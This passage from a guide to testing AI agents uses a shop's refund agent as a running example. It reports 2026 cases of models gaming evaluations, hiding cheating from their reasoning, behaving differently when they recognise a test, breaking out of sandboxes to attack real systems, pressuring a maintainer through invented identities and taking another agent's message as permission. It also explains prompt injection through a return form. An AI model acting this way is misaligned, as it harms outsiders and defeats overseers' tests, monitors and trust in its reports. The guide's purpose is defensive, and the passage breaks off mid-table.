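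Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had made a task impossible to solve by misconfiguring it, and the model tried to reach the institute's own infrastructure from outside.

Asking the models about their conduct was an unreliable check. They didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but called it permitted, which AISI says may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules. The reasoning traces were also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In some traces, a model considered whether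 a step would be cheating and then took it.

For its published capability results, AISI also has people review the transcripts. It reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without a reviewer catching it. Manual review can remove the cases that reviewers recognise, but it can't rule out others. AISI claims only that manual review and automated tools together can often detect cheating today. It warns that these methods may become less effective as models improve, and that pressure to publish quickly may leave too little time for them.

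### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on it both as a single agent and as a team in which a coordinating agent assigned the searches. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic corrected both scores in the model's system card after running a better check for cheating.

In the multi-agent test, the new check flagged 11 questions that the model had answered in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and ran those questions again, and the model still answered 8 of them correctly. The three it missed lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.94%.

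In two of the 11 cases, the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the protected answer key. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes one of these trials, which began with hundreds of honest but unsuccessful searches and used about 30 million tokens. The model then reasoned that such an oddly specific question might come from a benchmark. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed. In four cases, the model looked for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply, so recognising a test can lower a score as well as raise it.

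The Decoder also reports that unintended solutions were more common with several agents (0.87% of questions) than with one (0.24%). The real gap may be smaller, because the system card describes the three single-agent cases as additional ones that the original check had missed. The 0.24% figure may therefore leave out cases that Anthropic had already caught.

A correction of a quarter of a point hardly affects a comparison between models, because harnesses and chance can produce much larger differences. The flagged cases still matter, partly because they included long searches on hard questions, and a developer who tests with a small budget might never see what the agent does after hundreds of failures. Other models may also be affected more. When Anthropic repeated the check on Sonnet 4.6, only 5 of 11 flagged answers were still correct after the rerun, and the score fell by 0.55 points.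 The behaviour could also have consequences outside a test. Anthropic doesn't regard these cases as an alignment failure, since nothing in the instructions restricted the search, but it acknowledges that they raise concerns about how far a model might go to finish a task. If the shop's agent responded to a failed payment by looking for another way to make the database show a refund, one such case would be worth investigating even if the pass rate didn't change.

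### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length defined as how long a skilled person would need. It counts a trial as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that Sol did this more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. The estimate depended on how METR scored those trials:

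| Treatment of cheating trials | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimates differ so much because METR has very few long tasks, so a handful of trials can change the task length at which the estimated success rate falls to half.

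Each rule also changes what the result means. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the result measures how often the model completes the work legitimately. On that rule, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But the rule may understate what Sol could do, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it, as Opus 4.6 did on 8 of its 11 BrowseComp questions. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out trials with cheating is fair only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. For Sol, leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

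METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Under a confidentiality agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, but it states that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

The most useful next step would have been to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, but that is expensive when tasks run for hours, and the model may find another loophole. METR also suspects that its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks affect how often models cheat. That suspicion is worth taking seriously because GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often than Sol on AISI's tasks.

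### How well models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, even if it doesn't cheat. This is a serious problem for a test of how it will behave with customers.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. It answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange served a practical need or measured the model. The study scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest.

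The choice of transcripts may have raised the models' scores. Agents with tools produced 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the tests, so a model could score above 0.5 partly by telling coding sessions from short questions. Li and colleagues found that every model they compared was also more likely to judge a transcript to be real use if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. A set of questions chosen for one model could also lower another model's score by up to 0.08.

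Their benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this unprompted, and the two can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK institute for two versions of Claude. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But the share of trials in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who searched transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

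### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes what models do. Some evidence for a large effect comes from steering, which means changing a model's internal activity. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a steering experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarises a study by the company Goodfire and the UK institute, which found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. OpenAI also accepts that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

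By contrast, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that when open reasoning models mentioned a test in their reasoning, it had little effect on their behaviour, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They compared answers with and without such a mention, and also wrote the beginning of the reasoning themselves to see whether a mention would change what followed.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Knecht and colleagues tested the effect of writing the thought down, and a model may recognise a test without doing so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes an experiment in which models trained on documents about the design of evaluations scored as safer without mentioning a test. A small effect from writing the thought down therefore doesn't show that recognising a test has a small effect.

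Steering also has a weakness, because a feature for suspicious content may respond to more than tests. Suppressing it could make a model less wary in general, which might cause some of the extra misbehaviour.

The effect also varies between models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that greater awareness made some models more likely to refuse harmful requests and others more likely to comply. A model might comply because it has inferred that a simulation can't cause real harm. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure. AUROC measures only recognition, so a high value is a reason to doubt a behavioural test but doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

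For now, models that recognise a test are a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. A model that knows it is being tested can easily be more honest or careful during the test. It can't solve a hard problem just by knowing this, unless the knowledge helps it find the answer, although it could deliberately do worse. A perfect score for checking customers' identities is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will perform in real use than a good score for calculating refunds.

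One response is to make the test resemble real use. After taking steps to protect users' privacy, OpenAI replays past conversations from its products with a new model and observes its behaviour. The shop could do the same with old support conversations. Replaying conversations shows what is likely to happen in ordinary use, but OpenAI considers purpose-built tests better for rare, severe risks. The method also requires a product that already has users, and the replayed conversations still contain the old model's replies. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, the original author still influenced the ratings.

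### Defences and what they cost

Keeping tasks private is the simplest protection against contamination, but it means outsiders can't check them. Other researchers used SWE-bench's public logs to find out how far a newly discovered loophole had affected its leaderboard. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators compromise by publishing a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. However, private tasks don't stop an agent from exploiting the grader. CAISI found the highest rate of cheating on its non-public version of CVE-Bench.

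Restricting the network prevents an agent from looking up answers during a test. CAISI had left internet access open on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software, but it now runs its coding tests offline. For security tasks, it allows software installation and a list of approved sites, because agents had also used the internet legitimately to read documentation. Blocking too much makes an agent look less capable than it would be in use. A test of web search needs internet access, so Anthropic blocks particular sites and has to update the list as it finds new leaks. The shop's agent needs only the database and a test version of the payment tool, so the team can block everything else with little downside. The team should also remove answers from the test environment, since CAISI once found the solution to a Cybench task in a configuration file that agents could access.

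Explicit rules make it clearer which shortcuts count as cheating. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up any further details about a vulnerability, although human researchers would normally download the software and study it. The new rules allow models to do the same and ban only published analyses and attack code. Under these rules, an attempt fails if the model causes the required effect without using the intended vulnerability. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from CAISI's review tool.

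But rules need enforcement, because some models in AISI's study considered the rules and broke them anyway. A rule about scoring or failed attempts also reveals that the task is a test. The shop can avoid this by writing its rules as ordinary business instructions, such as "record a refund only after the payment tool confirms it", and giving the agent the same instructions in real use.

Hidden graders make it harder to satisfy the checks without doing the task. A coding benchmark can run extra tests with different values, which would expose a program that simply returns the answers the visible tests expect. The evaluation harness can also restore any test files the agent has changed. But a hidden check may enforce a requirement the agent was never told about, as happened in many SWE-bench tasks. The shop can avoid this risk by comparing the refunds table with the payment tool's log, because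 every genuine refund appears in both.

Transcript review can find cheating that the other defences didn't prevent, but spot checks are likely to miss rare cases. If 0.3% of trials involve cheating, as on Cybench, a random sample of 100 transcripts will contain no examples about 74% of the time. Reviewing every transcript requires a tool like CAISI's. That tool became more reliable when given the intended solution to each task, but a file of solutions could also leak.

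When trials remain in doubt, the team can report how many it flagged and the score with and without them. This takes little extra work if the team has kept every trial's result, and it lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the scoring rule. It can't correct for cheating that nobody noticed, and it gives a range instead of a single number. For a result like Sol's, that range may be too wide to use. The shop should decide in advance which figure it will use for its decision, so that nobody can choose the more flattering one afterwards. It should also rerun the flagged tasks after closing the loophole.

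## Containing agents and testing safeguards

The shop tests its agent on a copy of the database with a test version of the payment tool, so a bad trial shouldn't cost anyone money, but this works only if the agent can't reach any real systems. In 2026, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI reached systems that belonged to outsiders. The shop has to secure the test environment before using it to check any safeguards.

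### Three tests that reached the outside world

In July 2026, AISI had seven models attack simulated computer networks in search of protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

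These agents did not break out of their test environment; AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules, although agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation. General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

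AISI used to give agents internet access by default in this kind of test, but now requires a reason for it. It also committed to live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a task's scope, and to more checks that each task has a legitimate solution. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its evaluation design, and could resume most of its evaluations.

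Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or was watching the logs live. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until it searched its old transcripts in July.

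Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' own conduct, including their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, because Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after recognising that its target was real.

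Anthropic now asks its testing partners to keep evaluations offline by default, verify the isolation before each one, and confirm that each task is solvable. It also recommends writing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it finds is real.

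OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents at OpenAI got past their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation, shared discoveries with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to find answers to their tasks, a kind of cheating that usually only inflates a score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

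OpenAI had monitors and filters for its products but had not applied them to these evaluations. One of its teams saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not grasp how serious this was. OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and required monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If responders can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert, they are expected to pause the activity.

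Most of these failures could occur in a much smaller test. Before each run, the shop's team can try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine and confirm that the attempt fails. It should also check that the test payment tool holds no credentials for the real account. Invented customers need email addresses that can't belong to anyone, because in one of Anthropic's incidents the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The configuration the team already saves with each result can also help it check later whether a fault affected a run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in a single test scenario, and argues that customers should be able to find out whether such a fault affected their own runs.

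### Why written limits are not enough

AISI later tested whether clearer instructions would have prevented behaviour like this. It gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated internet and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack. Astra may have detected that the internet was simulated, which could have affected its behaviour.

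AISI also edited a summary of Mythos 5's actions in the July incident to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, then restarted the model from that summary. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. In separate replays by Anthropic, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Those replays started from a chosen point in the original transcript, so 83% is not the chance that a fresh run would lead to an attack.

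These were cybersecurity tests with safeguards switched off, and a refund agent is unlikely to behave the same way. In a test OpenAI designed after its incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and instructions ChatGPT normally uses in production. Still, a written rule only makes a forbidden action less likely. If an action must never happen even once, the shop needs a limit that prevents it whatever the model outputs.

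### Testing each safeguard in three ways

A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harmful actions by a deployed system. The shop has to test whether each one stops the harmful action, whether it interferes with ordinary refunds, and whether it still works when someone tries to defeat it. The table lists possible tests in the order a refund would reach the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Harmful action | Ordinary work | Deliberate attempt to defeat it |
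|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Request $480 for the $48 kettle | Replay past refunds that were correct | Split a large payment into small ones |
| Isolated execution | Connect to an outside address | Run the suite and look for blocked connections | Have a strong model search for a way out |
| Input filtering | Hide an instruction in a return note | Send in ordinary complaints | Rewrite the note after each failure |
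| Check before a tool runs | Propose a payment on the wrong order | Propose payments from correct trials | Add a convincing but false reason |
| Human approval | Put bad requests in the clerks' queue | Measure delays and wrong refusals | Hide the problem in a polished summary |
| Monitoring | Replay an earlier failure | Count alarms on a normal day | Spread payments over several days |
| Stopping and undoing | Halt the agent halfway through a refund | Time how long customers wait | Try the old credentials after the halt |

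The team should test each safeguard alone before testing them together. If an attack fails against the whole system, the input filter may have missed it before the payment limit stopped it. A log of which safeguard acted would show this.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The shop can put its most important limits in the payment service, which is ordinary software outside the model. For example, the service could refuse any single refund above $100, refunds totaling more than the customer paid for the order, and any payment to a card other than the original. It could also require a record of a successful identity check. The agent has no access to these rules, so even a persuasive customer message can't get it to change them.

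The agent also needs only limited access to data. Once a customer has proved her identity, the database can show the agent only her orders. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and warns against relying on prompts alone. The guidance covers test environments, not production, but this advice applies equally well to a live refund agent.

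The payment service needs a daily maximum as well as a limit on each payment, because an agent that wrongly pays $90 could do it again for the next hundred customers. The team can test these rules without a model by calling the payment service directly. It can request refunds of $100.00 and $100.01, send two refunds for the same order at the same moment, and replay last year's correct refunds to see how many the rules would have blocked. If the shop sells many items for more than $100, the limit will send a lot of legitimate refunds to the clerks.

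### Isolating the agent's computer

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. The refund agent doesn't need to write code or browse the web, so the shop can leave those tools out. A coding agent does need them, so its sandbox has to allow some access, but not too much.

An agent's sandbox may not be running. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, says that if its agent platform can't start the sandbox, the job runs without one and leaves only a warning in the log. The job may still finish normally, so a team that checks only the results wouldn't notice. A newer setting makes the job fail instead, though GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software image. A sensible test is to attempt a forbidden connection from inside the agent's environment, because a configuration file shows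 only the intended setup.

Every service that the agent is allowed to contact also extends its reach, because the service may have connections the agent lacks. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internal service that could reach the internet.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of the software company Coder, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome. It recommends a published scale that scores each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means a restriction isn't enforced, and 1 means the program can ignore it. A score of 2 means other software enforces it but an operator could change the settings, and 3 means the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly. The scale helps distinguish restrictions a program can ignore from those it can't. But a high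 score can't rule out unknown flaws, and OpenAI had tested its sandbox before agents found flaws in it.

OpenAI now looks for such flaws continuously. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models that try to reach the internet or contact agents they shouldn't. Anthropic advises containing such tests by running them offline under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and telling the model to stop and report if it gets out.

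### Prompt injection and untrusted text

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows the writer's instructions instead of its operator's. It works because the operator's rules, the user's message and the results of tool calls all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark which parts are instructions, but a model may still obey a sentence in text meant only as information.

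A dishonest customer could tell the agent directly that a manager has approved her refund. She could also write the claim on the return form, which the agent reads later when it looks up the parcel. The indirect method is easier to overlook because the text comes from the shop's own database.

The shop could use several defences. A classifier can scan incoming text for instructions and remove them. The harness can mark customers' text as information and tell the model not to obey it. In a stricter design, a second model without tools reads the message and fills in a form with the order number and the reason for the return, and the agent that can make payments sees only the form. Each defence has drawbacks. Some honest customers have spoken to a manager, so a filter that deletes every mention of one will delete claims the agent needs to investigate. A form may have no space for a customer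 who returned two orders in one box.

The 2026 incidents include agents accepting permission from sources that had no authority to give it. One OpenAI agent reasoned that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automatic. The shop's agent could make the same mistake if a return form contained the word "approved". But these cases don't measure how well any defence against prompt injection works, and they give no success rate the shop could apply to its own agent.

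Prompt injection also falls outside some incident plans. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with two other US agencies, sets out ten voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that this definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection. Unauthorised payments could therefore qualify if the agent made them on its own initiative, but not if a customer tricked it into making them. Fraudulent customers are probably the greater danger to the shop, so its plan needs to cover both cases.

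To evaluate a defence, the team should measure two things:

- **Attack success** is the share of attack trials that end in the harmful outcome, such as a payment the customer wasn't owed. The grader should check the refunds table rather than the agent's reply.
- **Lost usefulness** is the fall in the pass rate on ordinary tasks when the team switches the defence on.

Either figure alone can mislead. A filter that blocks every message reduces attack success to zero but makes the agent useless. The team also needs to run the attacks with the defence switched off, because if they still fail, the test hasn't shown that the defence does anything.

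A fixed set of attacks tests the defence only against people who know nothing about it. Real attackers can see that an attempt failed and reword it, so testers should do the same, and the team should record how many attempts they needed. It can then report the share of attacks that succeed at least once in ten attempts, which is pass@10 applied to the attacker. If customers can contact the shop as often as they like, this figure is more relevant than the success rate of a single message.

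### Checking an action before it happens

After the agent decides to make a payment, another check can run before the payment tool receives the request. Anthropic introduced a check of this kind for its internal cybersecurity tests. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI ran its review system on some of the transcripts from its incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

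At the shop, code can confirm that the order belongs to the verified customer, that the goods came back and that the delivery date is within the return period. A model can handle less exact questions, such as whether the conversation supports the stated reason for the refund. The model will sometimes be wrong, and the number of false alarms depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are.

Suppose that the check catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the others, and that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful (these figures are illustrative). Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are not:

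- real alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998
- all alarms: 95 + 1,998 = 2,093

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5%, are real. The check also misses five harmful actions. Catching those five would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about a third.

The team could easily miss this problem in testing. If half the actions in its test set are attacks, about 98% of the alarms will be real, and the check will look excellent. The team should measure the false-alarm rate on a large sample of ordinary refunds, then calculate the expected number of alarms from a realistic estimate of how often harmful actions occur.

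A second check can reduce the clerks' work. About 1 in 22 of the 2,093 flagged actions is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all actions, so a slower and more expensive review is worth running on them. This helps only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and two models that read the same conversation may both be misled by the same false story.

### Asking a person to approve

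The shop may want a clerk to approve steps that are hard to reverse. But if every alarm in the example went to the clerks, they would see about 21 harmless requests for each harmful one. After enough harmless requests, they may start approving without looking closely, a problem called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's training work offers some indirect evidence. In spring 2026, its automated monitors flagged training environments that might reward cheating, and people decided how to handle each one. New environments arrived faster than the company could vet them. Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but reviewers may also have lacked time or misunderstood the warnings. Anthropic didn't report whether they made more mistakes as the number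 of warnings grew.

Human review worked in AISI's incident, where the maintainer of the open-source project rejected the malicious code even though several invented people argued for it. But the maintainer was judging one unusual proposal, unlike a clerk at the end of a long queue. AISI observed that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

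The shop should therefore ask for approval only for unusual requests where a mistake would be expensive, such as a refund above the $100 limit or to a new card. The clerk should see the order and the proposed payment from the database, because the agent's summary may repeat the mistake that led to the request. If nobody answers, the payment shouldn't go through. An automatic reply like the one Astra received must never count as approval.

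The team can measure fatigue by planting incorrect requests in the clerks' normal queue, with payment disabled for them. It can then compare how many the clerks reject at the start and end of a shift, and on quiet and busy days. The clerks should know such tests happen, but not which requests are planted. If they approve planted requests about as often as genuine ones, the approval step only adds delay.

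### Monitoring and stopping

The earlier checks examine one action at a time, so they can miss patterns that a monitor could detect across many actions. For example, twenty refunds of $90 to customers who all registered yesterday might each satisfy the payment rules. The shop can compare refunds with returned goods, set an alert for unusual totals, and add to the database a fake order that no real request should touch. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes a similar use of decoys, called canaries, to reveal agents that have exceeded their permitted access.

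Teams can test a monitor by replaying an incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring would have alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the replay doesn't show how the system would handle something unfamiliar, because OpenAI had already used its investigation to improve how well a monitor detects this kind of behaviour.

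A real incident in September 2026 was a better test. A model in training reached the internet through a network fault, and the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this was a single case, and OpenAI was already watching for incidents of this kind.

Monitoring that depends on reading a model's reasoning may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The shop can reduce this risk by monitoring payments as well as text and keeping the logs where the agent can't edit them.

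An alert is useful only if someone can act on it in time. The shop can stop the agent by revoking its credentials at the payment service, which works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. New requests can then go to the clerks. The agent should also stop if the monitor fails. The team can test this by switching the monitor off during a trial and checking that payments stop.

A mistaken refund is easiest to undo before the money is sent. The shop's policy allows up to five working days for a refund, so the shop can hold each payment for a few hours and cancel it if an alarm goes off in that time. Holding payments won't help if the agent sends one customer another customer's address, so the shop has to check for that kind of mistake beforehand.

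Stopping an agent can itself cause errors. If the team halts the agent after it requests a payment but before it records the result, the agent may pay the customer again when it restarts. In a good drill, the team stops the agent at that point and then checks the refunds table. The US agencies advise operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls all work before restarting an agent.

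### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose that the team tests the complete system with 300 attacks and none of them produces a wrongful payment. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

A system that fails once in every hundred attacks would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). If the system passes, the team can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attacks, so ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks without a failure.

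The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 attacks ten times each gives 300 trials but only 30 different attacks, and all of them may share a weakness that a real attacker wouldn't have. One trial can affect another. In AISI's incident, an agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the rate of 10 in 122 runs is a poor estimate of how often an isolated agent would misbehave.

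The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the team tested. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct as serious as that in the 2026 incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured security challenge with no permitted solution. The shop could add a task in which the payment tool is broken, and pass the agent only if it hands the request to a clerk without trying another way to pay.

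The shop can block the most expensive mistakes in code instead of relying on this statistic. Even 3,000 clean trials could not prove that the model will never request $480 for a $48 kettle, but the payment service can refuse that request every time. The team can verify the rule by reading a few lines of code and testing amounts on either side of the limit.

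## Turning the suite into a release routine

The shop's developers will keep changing the agent after the suite and safeguards are in place. They will reword its instructions, add a tool or move to a newer model. Each time, someone has to decide whether the new version may handle customers' money. If the team hasn't agreed beforehand what counts as a bad result, it can easily explain one away, especially when the release is late.

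*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is common. The researchers interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements. One asked her colleagues what they would do if their chatbot scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how well the customer's documents support its answers. The best answer she got was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score could lead them to withdraw the product. Another said that teams release products with faults they discovered late and then never find the money to fix them.

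The study gives two causes. The first is that valid feedback can be vague. When a young woman found a training chatbot patronising, its makers couldn't tell whether to change its tone, its persona or the length of its replies. The second is that even a precise score can be hard to explain, because the instructions, model, search component and many settings all affect it.

The study recommends planning the tests while designing the product, recording what each change did, and changing one thing at a time. This advice comes partly from teams that said it had worked for them, and the researchers didn't test it. The interviews took place in early 2025 and covered language-model products in general, not agents specifically. Still, a written routine directly addresses the lack of a plan. It won't trace a fault to its cause, so the team also has to read transcripts.

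### The shop's procedure

Suppose the shop's agent has improved and now passes nearly all of its 40 original tasks. The team now uses these as a regression suite and has written 20 harder tasks as a capability suite. The table shows the shop's procedure. All numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Rule | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Start | After any change to the model, instructions, tools, harness or return policy, after any incident, and every Monday | Developers |
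| Test | Run both suites five times, then the attacks on the safeguards | Developers |
| Regression gate | At most 5 failures in 200 trials, and no task that fails 3 or more of its 5 trials | Head of customer service may override in writing |
| Never-break gate | No attempt to pay without an identity check, pay the wrong person or pay more than the order cost, and no attack that obtains money | Nobody may override |
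| Read | Every failure and 20 passes | Refund clerks |
| Release | Clerks approve every payment for a week, then the agent pays alone on 5%, 25% and finally all eligible requests | Head of customer service |
| Monitor | Audit 50 random decisions a week | Refund clerks |
| Roll back | After any never-break violation, or three wrong decisions in one week's audit | Anyone on duty |
| Learn | Turn each incident into a task within five working days | Owner of the suite |

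The Monday run is meant to catch changes the team didn't make, such as a provider replacing the model behind an unchanged name. During development, a smaller run is often enough. In *How we build evals for Deep Agents*, the software company LangChain describes labeling each test by what it examines, such as memory or tool use, so that developers can save money by running only the relevant group. The shop could do the same while someone is repairing the order search. Before a release, it needs the full run, because a change to the search tool might break something that seems unrelated.

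A low score on the capability suite doesn't block a release, because its tasks are meant to be hard and a version that fails most of them may still be better than the one customers use now.

The power to override belongs to someone who is responsible for the refunds, not to the developer who wants to release the change. Each override needs a written reason and an end date. If nobody has fixed the fault by then, the shop goes back to the old version. If the grader is faulty, the team should repair it and apply it to both the old version and the new one instead of using an override.

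### Choosing the number of failures to allow

Since a regression suite holds tasks that the agent already passes, it is tempting to require a perfect score. But suppose that the agent succeeds in 99% of trials. Its chance of passing all 200 is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The shop would block this agent 87% of the time, and its developers would soon stop taking the gate seriously.

To find the effect of allowing five failures, the team adds up the chances of exactly 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 failures. If *p* is the chance that a trial fails, the chance of exactly *j* failures is

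C(200, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ʲ

The totals for three agents are:

| Trials the agent passes on average | Chance of release with no failures allowed | Chance of release with up to five allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 98% |
| 97% | 0.2% | 44% |
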